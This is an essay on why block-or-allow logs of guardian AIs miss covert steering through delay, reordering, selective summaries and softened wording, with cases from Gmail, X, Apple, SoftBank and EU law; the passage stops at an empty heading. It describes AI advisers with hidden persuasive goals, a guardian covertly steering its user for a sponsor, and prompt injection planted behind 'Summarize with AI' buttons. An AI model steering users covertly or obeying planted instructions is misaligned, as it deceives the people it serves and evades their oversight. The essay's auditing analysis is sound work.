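# What block-or-allow logs miss when a guardian AI reorders, delays, summarises or softens messages

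## What a guardian AI is and what its log records

A guardian AI is an AI system that stands between a person and incoming messages, posts or other AIs, and decides what reaches the person and in what form. A spam filter does a small part of this. A guardian may also hold a message until the evening, rank one sender's messages above another's, summarise a long thread in three lines or soften an angry letter. Complete guardians are still mostly proposals and prototypes, though many of their parts are in everyday use.

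Whoever runs such a system can keep a log of its decisions for the user or an auditor to check. The simplest kind, a verdict log, records only "blocked" or "allowed" for each item. It is good evidence of what the guardian kept out. But a guardian can also influence its user by changing the order, timing, length or wording of the items it lets in. The log will correctly list those items as "allowed" without showing the changes.

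### Why people would want one

One reason is volume. The other is persuasion, and the worry is increasingly about persuasion by other AIs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that evidence of AI systems' ability to produce manipulative content had grown since the previous edition in January 2025. It also cited research suggesting that people find AI content more persuasive when they interact with the system for longer and in more personal ways. That finding also applies to a guardian that handles someone's mail every day.

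In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes trying to phone a great-aunt and repeatedly reaching a full voicemail box. She no longer trusted herself to recognise phone scams, so her daughter screened everything. Gwern expects to need similar help within a few years and proposes a personal AI that emulates one user's values and takes on jobs such as "screening all messages for advanced attacks". Gwern argues that such an AI would be trustworthy because it is by definition allied with its user. The great-aunt's daughter is presumably allied with her too, but the great-aunt has no independent way to know which calls her daughter turned away or how faithfully she relayed the rest.

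Some experimental evidence suggests that a protective AI can work. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people discuss four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to put to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the figure fell to 30.4%, even though the warden was the weaker model. The protection varied by task, and the drop of 19 percentage points in the hiring task was not statistically significant. The warden could only advise the person and, unlike a guardian AI, could not change how the adviser's messages appeared when they arrived.

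### The parts already exist in Gmail

On 8 January 2026 Google announced AI features for Gmail, which has more than 3 billion users according to Munis (2026), *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*. In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google said one reason for the features was that email volume was at an all-time high. The main new feature was AI Inbox, a view that picks out important messages and moves "high-stakes items" to the top. It identifies important senders using signals such as whom the user often writes to, who is in their contacts list, and what relationships it can infer from message text.

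AI Inbox changes the form of messages as well as their order. Beta footage described by Information Age showed only suggested to-dos and topics with short summaries, with no individual emails. In a hands-on review, Android Authority found a "View" button beside each task that opens the original email. The user therefore reads the AI's description before the email itself, which they may never open. In October, Google began extending AI Inbox to paying customers in the United States of Workspace, its suite for organisations. According to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), administrators had no control over the feature.

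Gmail's summaries of long threads have spread further, and by June they were live worldwide, including for free accounts (Android Authority, *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone*, 2026). On 10 November Google posted a notice extending them, along with a drafting tool, to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) quotes the notice: "These features will be ON by default and can be disabled by the user." The features depend on a broader setting called smart features, which is on by default except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan.

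Alamo found that Google's help pages list no separate switch for the summaries. To remove them, a user must turn off smart features, which also removes the sorting of mail into tabs and several writing aids. Infobae's *Google amplía Gemini en Gmail* (2026) reported that administrators can disable Gemini, the AI model behind these features, in Gmail for their whole organisation. Alamo found that switch listed only for two enterprise plans and a few education plans. On other plans, an administrator can set a default, which each user may override.

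Even delay has a counterpart in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated workflows. In November Google added a "Wait until" step, and Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives its maximum set pause as 14 days.

Gmail is relevant because it shows that a developer who wanted to build a guardian would find tools for ranking, summarising and holding messages already available, and users accustomed to all of them. None of this is evidence that Google steers anyone, and Gmail is not a guardian AI in the full sense, because nobody has appointed it to protect them from persuasion.

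### How an append-only log works

An auditor can rely on a log only if nobody can alter or remove its past entries without detection. The standard way to ensure this is to use an append-only log.

Each log entry is a short line of text about one decision. The software runs the entry through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns text of any length into a short string called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

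Next the software chains the entries together by feeding each hash into the one after it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. If someone later changes entry 57 from "blocked" to "allowed", the stored h₅₇ no longer matches the text. Correcting h₅₇ makes h₅₈ wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

An operator with full control of the log could still recompute every hash from entry 57 onwards and present a chain that looks intact. Checkpoints guard against this. At set times the operator sends the latest 32-byte hash to another party, perhaps an auditor or the user's own phone, which keeps it. Anyone can then recompute the chain up to that point and compare the result with the stored copy. This reveals only changes made after the checkpoint, so a checkpoint sent at noon won't expose a change made at 11:50 to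 an entry from 9:14.

A plain chain is slow to check, because confirming one entry means working through every later entry up to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree is faster to check. The software hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. The operator sends out the root as the checkpoint. With 200 entries, the tree needs eight levels of pairing (2⁸ = 256), so an auditor who holds the root can confirm any one entry with at most eight other hashes, without seeing the other 199 entries. A similarly short proof confirms that today's tree still contains yesterday's unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees.

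All this machinery protects what the operator wrote down. It does nothing for what the operator never wrote down.

### One entry, and a day of 200

Here is an invented entry from a chained verdict log. The item is an email from the user's landlord announcing a rent rise and a deadline for objecting to it.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 57 | Place in the log |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:14:22 | When the guardian reached its verdict |
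| Item | email-8841 | Which message the verdict concerns |
| Verdict | allowed | The guardian did not block the message |
| Previous hash | 9f3c…a17e | Link to entry 56 |
| Entry hash | 41b0…6dd2 | Hash of the five fields above |

The entry has no field for when the email appeared on the user's screen, where it stood among the others, or which words the user saw. It would look the same whether the guardian showed the email at once, at the top and in full, or twelve hours later, near the bottom, as "Your landlord sent an update".

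Over a whole day, the user receives 200 items, say 90 emails, 70 posts and 40 messages from the AI agents of shops and colleagues. The guardian blocks nothing, so the log holds 200 "allowed" entries, correctly chained and safely checkpointed. The guardian could have shown the items in any of 200! orders, a number with 375 digits, and every one is compatible with those 200 verdicts. If the user stops after reading 30 items, the guardian has in effect chosen which 30 they read.

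### Steering, help and error

A soft intervention is a change to the timing, order, length or wording of an item that still reaches the person. Most soft interventions do what the person wanted a guardian to do. The troublesome kind is steering, which moves the person towards an end they did not choose and were not told about.

Holding the landlord's email until the evening is help if the user asked for household matters to wait until after work. It is steering if the guardian holds the email because its operator has found that calmer users keep paying their subscriptions, and the user doesn't know this. Leaving the deadline out of the summary because the model misread a date is an error. Entry 57 is the same in all three cases, and the user may lose the same amount of money.

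A guardian's errors can also lean in one direction. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden sometimes raised false alarms about honest advisers, and people then made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. In the hiring task it flagged ordinary talk of trade-offs as manipulation, and in the investment task it reinforced some people's existing fear of the worst case. Those participants could see the warnings and ignore them. A guardian with the same bias that demoted or delayed messages would repeatedly push its user towards caution without showing a warning the user could dispute. This counts as steering even if nobody designed it, because the definition above requires only that the user did not choose the end and does not know about it, whatever the motive.

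*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A log could document part of the covertness and provide circumstantial evidence of intent, but incentives and harm are mostly beyond what any log can record.

In their account, an incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward that a system receives in training. Suppose a guardian's training rewards it for how often the user opens the app. If an alarming order of items affects the user's mood and makes them check more often, that ordering raises the reward. Identifying this incentive requires knowing the training objective and the training data, and a record of daily operation contains neither. Finding the incentive would not prove much on its own, because a system may never act on an incentive it has.

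One definition of harm compares a person's actual situation with the one they would have been in if the system had not acted. A detailed log could record what the guardian changed, but not what would have happened if it had changed nothing. People also disagree about what the comparison should be, since having no filter might mean a chronological inbox, a random one or a rival's product, and about which changes in a person's beliefs count as damage.

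Intent is slightly easier to assess. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They want the term to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents. A log that recorded messages' positions and times could reveal such a pattern. If the landlord's emails sank to the bottom every day for six weeks, chance would be a poor explanation, but a clumsy rule about senders would still be a good one. Distinguishing such a rule from intent takes an experiment that changes how the guardian's actions affect the user and tests whether the guardian adapts to keep its influence.

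Covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of the attempt to influence them, is what a log can come closest to recording. If the guardian puts a notice on the screen ("summarised, tap for the original"), a log can record that it did so and when. It is harder to establish whether the user took the notice in. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking them whether it influenced them can itself prompt a yes. An auditor could still check whether a notice appeared, but a verdict log has no field for it.

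## How delay, reordering, summaries and softened wording pass as "allowed"

A guardian AI makes at least four decisions about each incoming message: whether to show it, when to show it, where to place it among the others, and how to word it. A block-or-allow log records only the first.

### The guardian as a function

A function, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that turns an input into an output. The guardian's input is a list of n items, and item i has an arrival time aᵢ and a text wᵢ. Its output gives four values for each item:

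G: (a₁, w₁), …, (aₙ, wₙ) → (v₁, p₁, d₁, w′₁), …, (vₙ, pₙ, dₙ, w′ₙ)

Here vᵢ is the verdict (1 for allowed, 0 for blocked), pᵢ is the item's position on the screen, dᵢ is the time it appears, and w′ᵢ is the text the user sees. A guardian that blocked and changed nothing would be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Each item would appear on arrival, in order of arrival and with its original wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes AI editing on social networks in much the same way. Its function f maps the opinion someone holds to the opinion others perceive, and f(x) = x when no AI intervenes.

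The verdict log records only v₁ to vₙ, one bit per item. Ten items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible logs, one for each combination of blocked and allowed. If the guardian allows all ten, it can show them in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and every order produces the same log.

Timing makes the number much larger. Suppose the guardian releases items in 12 hourly batches and can arrange each batch in any order. The first item can go into any of the 12 batches. The second has 13 possible places, because it can go before or after the first item if they share a batch. The third has 14, and so on up to 21 for the tenth, so there are 12 × 13 × … × 21, or about 1.28 trillion, possible displays. If the guardian can also show each item either in full or as a one-line summary, the total is 1,024 times larger, about 1.3 quadrillion, and all of these displays produce the same ten log entries.

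An auditor therefore can't use the log to reconstruct what appeared on the screen, however good the analysis. But recording the order of ten items would take only 22 bits.

### Delay

A delay changes dᵢ, the time at which an item appears. This matters when a message loses value with age, as an invitation or a warning does. A delay can also move a message up an inbox that lists the newest arrivals first. A message the guardian releases at noon may appear above everything that came in during the morning.

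The log entry for a held message contains the time of the verdict and the word "allowed". A second timestamp showing when the message appeared would reveal the delay.

The best-documented case is a delay of a few seconds. In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that X, formerly Twitter, was slowing links to sites that its owner, Elon Musk, had criticised. Morris (2023), in *Twitter was reportedly throttling traffic to sites Elon didn’t like*, put the wait at roughly five seconds for links to Facebook and the New York Times. X could do this because it replaces each link in a post with a short one that goes through its own servers. It removed some of the delays after the story appeared.

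The Markup (2023), a news organisation that investigates technology, tested which delays remained a month later. Its reporters picked 20 sites they thought X might be slowing and a random control group, then requested links from X every hour for four days. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 for the control sites. The delay was the same from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. It disappeared when the reporters sent the links to the four slowed sites through Bitly, another link-shortening service, so the sites themselves were not causing it.

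The Markup also cited 2017 Google research that found visitors were 32% more likely to abandon a site when its loading time rose from one second to three.

In October, readers using The Markup's testing tool found more slowed links. The Markup's *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* (2023) confirmed an average delay of 2.5 seconds on links to WhatsApp, most Messenger addresses and Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Every link still worked, so a log of whether each click reached its destination would have contained only successes. Two podcasters who earned much of their income through Patreon told The Markup that they hadn't known about the delay. The tests establish the delay and which sites it affected. X did not reply to either set of questions, so its motive remains an inference from the fact that the slowed sites were competitors.

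Those October measurements appear to be the last published test of the delay. More recent news concerns how widely posts containing links spread on X, not the delay. According to PPC Land, Musk said in July 2026 that X had dropped its penalty on such posts.

The Markup could time the links because anyone can click a public link. Outsiders can't run the same test on a private inbox, because only the guardian and its operator have access to each message's arrival time.

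### Reordering

Reordering changes pᵢ, the item's position, which matters because people often stop before the end of a list. A later section covers how strongly position affects what people read and do.

Gmail's AI Inbox, for example, lifts some emails "while demoting everything else", according to Thubron in *Google is putting even more AI into Gmail*. It ranks senders the user already deals with higher, so a first email from a hospital or a new landlord may be ranked low. That would be a side effect of ordinary ranking. Social media platforms sometimes demote posts on purpose and without notice, a practice known as shadow banning, which Friedmann (2026) discusses in *Great Disappearance Acts*.

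Raising one message in a queue lowers at least one other. A guardian can move a message from first place to tenth by raising each of the other nine one place, without acting on the first message directly. Each of those nine moves looks like a small favour to its sender. An auditor who saw only the demoted message's log entry would find no action taken on it.

Entries in a verdict log follow the order in which the guardian reached its verdicts, so their order doesn't reveal the reordering. To reveal it, the log would need to record each item's position on arrival and its position on the screen.

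### Selective summaries

A summary changes the text, w′ᵢ. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so an omission is not suspicious in itself, and every word that remains can be true. The omission matters to the reader if the missing part would have changed what they did. The log records the message as "allowed" because some form of it got through.

Hashes of the text that arrived and the text on the screen would take 64 bytes in total and prove that the two texts differed. But to see what the guardian left out, the auditor needs to compare the original with the summary.

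Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, combined several phone notifications from one app into a short summary that appeared to come from the app itself. In December 2024, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, some readers received a false summary under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. T3 reproduced the alert, which combined three stories. The error was in the first, and the other two were about Syria and South Korea. People also reported bad summaries of headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

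The BBC complained in December. In January 2025 Apple promised to make the AI's role clearer, then switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. It kept the summaries for other apps and put them in italics.

The news summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the red warning shown to users who turn the summaries on: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each summarised news alert also carries a footer naming Apple Intelligence. The reviewer in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week and could not recall any since they returned. This is one person's impression, and it is better evidence about false statements than about omissions, which are harder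 to notice.

As far as anyone has shown, Apple's case was an error, not steering. It came to light partly because anyone could compare the alert with the BBC's published headline. The same feature also summarises private texts and emails, on hundreds of millions of devices according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The sender of a private message does not see the summary, and the user has to open the message to check it. Apple's footer shows the user that there is something to check, which a verdict log does not, but it doesn't show what the summary left out.

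### Paraphrase and changes of tone

A guardian can also keep every point in a message but change its tone. "I need this today or I'm going to a lawyer" might become "I'd appreciate this today, as I'm considering legal advice". Both versions contain the deadline and the threat, but someone reading the second may reasonably decide that it can wait. Tone conveys urgency and how much the sender cares. For written messages, a diff (a record of the words added, removed or replaced) would reveal the change, but the verdict log again contains only "allowed".

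A diff of transcripts would miss a change in tone of voice. SoftBank (2024), the Japanese telecoms company, described a system in development called "Emotion Canceling", which would soften angry callers' voices for call-centre staff. It went on sale as SoftVoice on 2 February 2026. During the call, the software analyses features such as pitch and intensity and makes aggressive tones calmer without changing the caller's words. A transcript of what the caller said would therefore match a transcript of what the employee heard. To find the change, an auditor would need the original audio, or at least a measure of the voice before and after.

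SoftBank (2026) says that in tests the software cut an index of perceived anger in the processed audio by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) reported this as a reduction of over 30% in employees' mental burden, which is a larger claim. SoftBank says only that the results suggest the software can reduce stress.

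Companies have an understandable reason to buy SoftVoice, as Japan's labour ministry set October 2026 as the start of a requirement to protect staff from abusive customers. But a SoftBank official told Asia News Network that it is often hard to distinguish harassment from a legitimate complaint. The software softens both. An employee who knows it is running can allow for this, and may sensibly prefer it. If a guardian softened messages to a person's family and colleagues without telling them, they would have no reason to allow for it.

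SoftVoice can also record calls. SoftBank does not specify whether the recordings keep the caller's original voice or the softened one, which a manager reviewing a complaint would need to know.

### One morning's inbox

In this invented example, an energy supplier pays a guardian's operator a fee for each customer who stays, and the user doesn't know this. Five messages arrive before the user opens the inbox at 08:15. The inbox lists the oldest message first.

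| Message and arrival time | Faithful display | Steered display | Log entry in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison service, 07:05: "Your energy tariff ends tonight. Switch by 18:00 and save £340 a year." | 1st, on arrival, in full | 5th, at 17:40, in full | allowed |
| Energy supplier, 07:20: "Your tariff ends tonight. If you do nothing, you will pay £28 a month more." | 2nd, on arrival, in full | 3rd, by 08:15: "Your tariff changes tonight. You don't need to do anything." | allowed |
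| Friend, 07:40: "Get away from that supplier! They overcharged me for months and I'm still fighting for my £200." | 3rd, on arrival, in full | 4th, by 08:15: "I had a billing problem with that supplier and I'm sorting it out." | allowed |
| Dentist, 08:00: "Reminder: Thursday, 10:30." | 4th, on arrival, in full | 2nd, by 08:15, in full | allowed |
| Colleague, 08:10: "Can you send the slides by noon?" | 5th, on arrival, in full | 1st, by 08:15, in full | allowed |

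In the faithful version, the user learns by 08:16 that doing nothing will cost £28 a month and that a cheaper tariff is available until the evening. In the steered version, the user starts with the slides and reads that the tariff needs no action and that a friend once had trouble with a bill. The comparison arrives 20 minutes before the offer closes.

The operator could defend each change. Work comes first on a weekday, and the supplier's letter was routine. The friend sounded upset, and many people want marketing mail to wait until the evening. Nothing in the summary is strictly false, since the tariff does change and the user doesn't have to act. The sign of steering is that all three messages about the tariff changed in a way that helped the supplier. To see this, an auditor would need to compare the times, positions and texts of several messages, and the log records none of these. Even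 with that information, the auditor couldn't rule out coincidence from a single morning's messages.

### How small changes add up

The changes in that inbox were fairly large. A guardian could make much smaller changes to many more messages, and the total effect could still be large, because changes in the same direction add up instead of cancelling out as random errors tend to.

Suppose someone could score the anger in a message from 0 to 100. A guardian rewords 200 messages. Each rewording raises or lowers the score at random, typically by 10 points, and also reduces it by a further 2 points. In a single message, the random change hides the 2-point reduction. Averaged across all 200, the random changes shrink to about 10/√200, or 0.7 points, while the reduction is still 2 points. The user's correspondents now seem slightly calmer than they are, but a person checking the messages one at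 a time would probably pass them all.

When many people use the same AI, a second effect appears. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion with what they perceive of others' opinions. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the simplest version, the AI alters each opinion x like this:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

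The number ν (the Greek letter nu) is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and m is the fraction of the original opinion that it keeps. An AI with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8 keeps nine-tenths of each opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.8.

Take a group in which everybody starts at 0.5, and give each person's starting opinion a weight of 0.2 and the perceived opinions of others a weight of 0.8. (These numbers are chosen for illustration.) In the first round the AI makes each opinion of 0.5 look like 0.53, so everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. In the next round the AI alters opinions that have already moved. The group settles where another round changes nothing:

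x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

Solving this gives x ≈ 0.586. The group has moved by 0.086, almost three times the largest change the AI made to any single opinion (0.03). Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their own mind. Their simulations on data from real social networks also produced shifts in average opinion much larger than the AI's individual edits.

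The growth depends on the loop. If one person had such a guardian and everyone around them stayed at 0.5, that person would move to 0.524 and stop there. A personal guardian with few users would therefore have this smaller effect, while a popular one that leaned the same way for millions of people could have the larger one. These results come from a model, and a later section discusses how far real people move.

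### Where steering could come from

The energy supplier's fee is one possible source of steering. Steering can also happen without payment, and sometimes without anyone intending it. Different sources leave evidence in different places.

An operator usually gives an AI assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users may never see, and can use it to steer the assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users found an instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it. Users could catch the change because xAI lets them review Grok's system prompts, which a guardian's operator might not allow.

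An instruction's effect can be harder to spot than in that case. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok's "Explain this post" feature on X with posts about abortion. The context Grok supplied agreed more often with posts opposing abortion than with posts supporting abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline from X.

Sponsors influence a guardian through its operator's income. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms that sell both advertising and subscriptions, starts from the possibility that a sponsored product comparison will favour a product that suits the user less well. It adds that a more capable assistant can make advertising more valuable because it better understands what the user needs. By that reasoning, a guardian that reads all of someone's mail would be an unusually valuable place to advertise.

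*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. A short request from the user, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), removed the sponsorship effect in every model. Harmful sponsored products were an important exception, which educating users does not address. The remedy also works only if the user is asking a question. A guardian acts before its user knows what has arrived, and the user of the invented inbox had no reason to request a table of energy tariffs.

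Outsiders can plant text that an AI mistakes for instructions. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding such text behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button could tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count of attempts does not show how often they worked. A guardian would be an obvious target because its job is to read messages from strangers. If an instruction did reach its memory, it could affect rankings weeks later, even when no incoming message that day contained anything unusual.

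The remaining source is training. PPC Land's analysis of the ranking code that X published in January 2026 found no explicit rule against posts with links, which spread less because of what the system had learned from data on users' engagement. The language models that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied also shifted posts on contested topics in consistent directions, despite being told to preserve the posts' meaning. Either result could arise without anyone intending it, so an auditor might find no instruction or contract behind it.

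Apple's summaries show such a pattern. For its audit *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics ran 200 generated news stories through the model on Apple's devices. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when they were Black and over 80% when they were Hispanic or Asian. A single summary would look unremarkable whether or not it mentioned ethnicity. AI Forensics could find the pattern because it had all 200 originals to compare with the summaries.

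## The view that each decision needs only a label for its kind

The smallest fix for a verdict log, which records only "blocked" or "allowed", is to add a field that names what the guardian did to an item it let through, such as "demoted", "delayed" or "summarised". This labelled log keeps neither the original text nor the text the user saw. On this view, a short, true label is enough because it tells people where to look, and hardly anyone would read more.

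In the invented inbox with the energy tariff, the price comparison would carry the label "delayed", the supplier's letter "summarised" and the friend's message "reworded". The dentist's and the colleague's messages would have no label for timing or wording. A user who glanced at the list would see that the guardian had altered all three messages about the tariff and neither of the others. They wouldn't learn that the offer closed at 18:00, but they would know which originals to open.

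### Cheap, discreet and readable

A label takes up almost no space. One byte has eight bits, so it can mark any combination of eight kinds of action, and a day of 200 items needs 200 bytes. The log also gives away little about the user's correspondence, since it holds no message text. (An entry that names a clinic or a lawyer as the sender still reveals something, and data protection law would still apply to it.)

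The person affected can read a label without an auditor's help. The guardian could print "Held until 17:40: marketing" above the message itself.

YouTube's experience suggests that even a one-word label can be useful. In *An end to shadow banning* (2023), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen recounts how the company used to withhold advertising revenue from some videos without saying which. Creators usually couldn't tell, because their payment statements gave no figures for individual videos. In 2018 YouTube began showing the status of each video. Creators then saw what they took to be inconsistency and discrimination, and many criticised the company or looked for income elsewhere. The labels didn't prove them right, but gave them specific decisions to complain about, which they had lacked before.

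### No order is neutral

Any order favours some senders. Newest-first order favours people who write often, and alphabetical order favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. A log that treated each departure from arrival order as an intervention would therefore fill with trivial entries. If a guardian shuffled 200 items at random, on average only one would keep its original place, and the log would gain about 199 entries reading "moved".

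The energy inbox has the same problem on a small scale. All five messages changed position, including the dentist's reminder, so labelling each one "moved" would hide the one move that mattered. A labelled log could avoid this by using "demoted" only for items that the guardian moved down under a special rule. That only works if someone can say what counts as a special rule, a question that has already come up in European law.

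### Demotion in the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 3(t) defines content moderation to include measures that affect how visible content is. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts a user's content for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. The article's text, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists "demoting content" alongside removing it and disabling access to it.

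The service must send the affected user a statement of reasons that gives the measure taken, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or contract term relied on, and the ways to appeal. The main exception is for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly advertising spam. Leerssen reads the duty to notify as a general ban on shadow banning. Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission.

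The EU has gone further for news organisations. According to the European Parliament, since August 2025 the largest platforms have had to give media providers their reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting a piece's visibility under the platform's terms. Horten (2024), in *Shadow bans*, found that the UK's Online Safety Act lacks the DSA's procedural safeguards.

The DSA is only a loose match for guardian AIs because it protects the person who posted, not the person who reads. Applied literally to the landlord's email, Article 17 would require notifying the landlord but not the tenant. It also covers only restrictions that enforce a rule against the content, so it would not cover a guardian that held the email back to keep its user calm. The DSA is still a useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can name demotion as an act that requires notice.

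One of the platforms' main arguments against notices is that spammers who learn of a penalty will adapt to it. That argument is also weaker here, because a guardian would show the notice to its user and the spammer need never see it.

### Seven kinds of restriction, billions of statements

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to the database, lists seven values for a visibility restriction. A platform may select several at once. The right-hand column below gives the closest action a guardian might take.

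| Value in the database | Closest act by a guardian |
|---|---|
| Removal of content | Blocking an item |
| Disabling access to content | Blocking an item |
| Demotion of content | Moving an item down |
| Age restricted content | None, for an adult user |
| Restricting interaction with content | Switching off replies |
| Labelled content | Adding a warning |
| Other restriction | Delaying, summarising or rewording an item |

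A guardian would need its own list of labels, because most of what worries people about guardians would end up under "other", where the platform has 500 characters to explain its decision. There is also no separate field for the size of a demotion, so a post that dropped one place gets the same value as a post that nobody ever saw again.

The scheme works at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers eight platforms that filed 630.27 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353.12 million from eight platforms in the first 100 days, which is a similar daily rate. In July 2026, the European Commission listed about 3.07 billion statements on a search page that covers the previous six months.

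These totals are weak evidence of how often platforms demote content. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping had filed 52.2% of them and X only 0.03%, which does not match the relative size of the two services. Earlier research cited in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) also found that platforms differed in how they applied visibility restrictions. A platform with a low count of demotions may rarely demote content, or may demote a great deal without reporting it.

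### Mekić v X

A Dutch case shows how the duty to give reasons can fail. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the experience of Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam with more than 20,000 followers on X. In autumn 2023 he posted a criticism of an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. Other users then told him they had trouble finding his account, which seemed to have vanished from X's search suggestions, although X had sent him no notice.

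Mekić emailed X several times. After a month, X replied in general terms that its automated systems may restrict some accounts, without confirming or denying that they had restricted his. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that his posts about the proposal had triggered a restriction and said that X had since lifted it.

Mekić sued X, representing himself in a small claims procedure. X argued that removing an account from search was not a form of moderation that required a statement of reasons, and that explaining every such action would be disproportionate. On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court rejected both arguments. The DSA contains no general exception for cost, and it requires platforms to give the statement without being asked. The court awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, the share of his subscription fee for the days when X had hidden his account.

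The ruling strengthens the legal precedent for labels, but Mekić found out only because other people noticed. Leerssen points out that anyone can check whether an account is missing from search by typing its name, but a demotion in a recommendation feed is much harder to prove. A guardian's user is less likely to find out than Mekić was, because nobody else sees their inbox.

### Where ranking ends and demotion begins

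The line between ranking a post and demoting it is less clear than the line between leaving it online and removing it. No order is neutral, so a post has no natural position from which to measure a demotion. Some scholars have concluded that the law can't regulate demotion at all. Leerssen is a little more hopeful, and his solution depends on how the software works.

Facebook's own description of its feed has three steps. Software gathers several hundred candidate posts, then scores each one for how likely the user is to engage with it. Further checks for things like spam and borderline content may then lower the score. Leerssen proposes counting only the last step as demotion. In simplified form:

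sᵢ = rᵢ × mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the relevance score of item i, mᵢ is a later adjustment, and sᵢ is the final score, which sets the item's place in the list. An item counts as demoted when mᵢ is below 1.

Suppose a guardian gives the landlord's email a relevance score of 0.80 and four other messages scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45, so the email ranks first. If a rule about stressful messages then halves its score to 0.40, the email drops to fifth place and the guardian should record the decision as "demoted". The guardian can also calculate the size of the drop by ranking the list again without the rule. The same calculation would reveal much less on a social network, because a post's reach depends on how thousands of people respond to it.

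Suppose instead that the guardian learned in training that this user closes the app after hearing from the landlord, so it gives the email a relevance score of 0.40 from the start. The email again ranks fifth, but no later rule put it there, so there is nothing in the log to label.

Leerssen gives a real example of this. When Facebook introduced new reactions in 2016, it counted them as stronger signs of engagement than a "Like". It later found that the "Angry" reaction was strongly associated with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut its weight to zero. Posts that attracted "Angry" reactions lost reach, but under his definition Facebook had demoted none of them. He warns that Article 17 could encourage platforms to move their most controversial measures into the part of the ranking process that doesn't count as moderation.

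The DSA partly covers this gap through Article 27, which requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems. Leerssen suggests that such disclosures should ideally come with a list of changes over time. A guardian's operator could label individual demotions in the log and announce changes to the scoring separately. Users would then know that the scoring had changed, but not which of their messages had moved down as a result.

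### What the statements leave out

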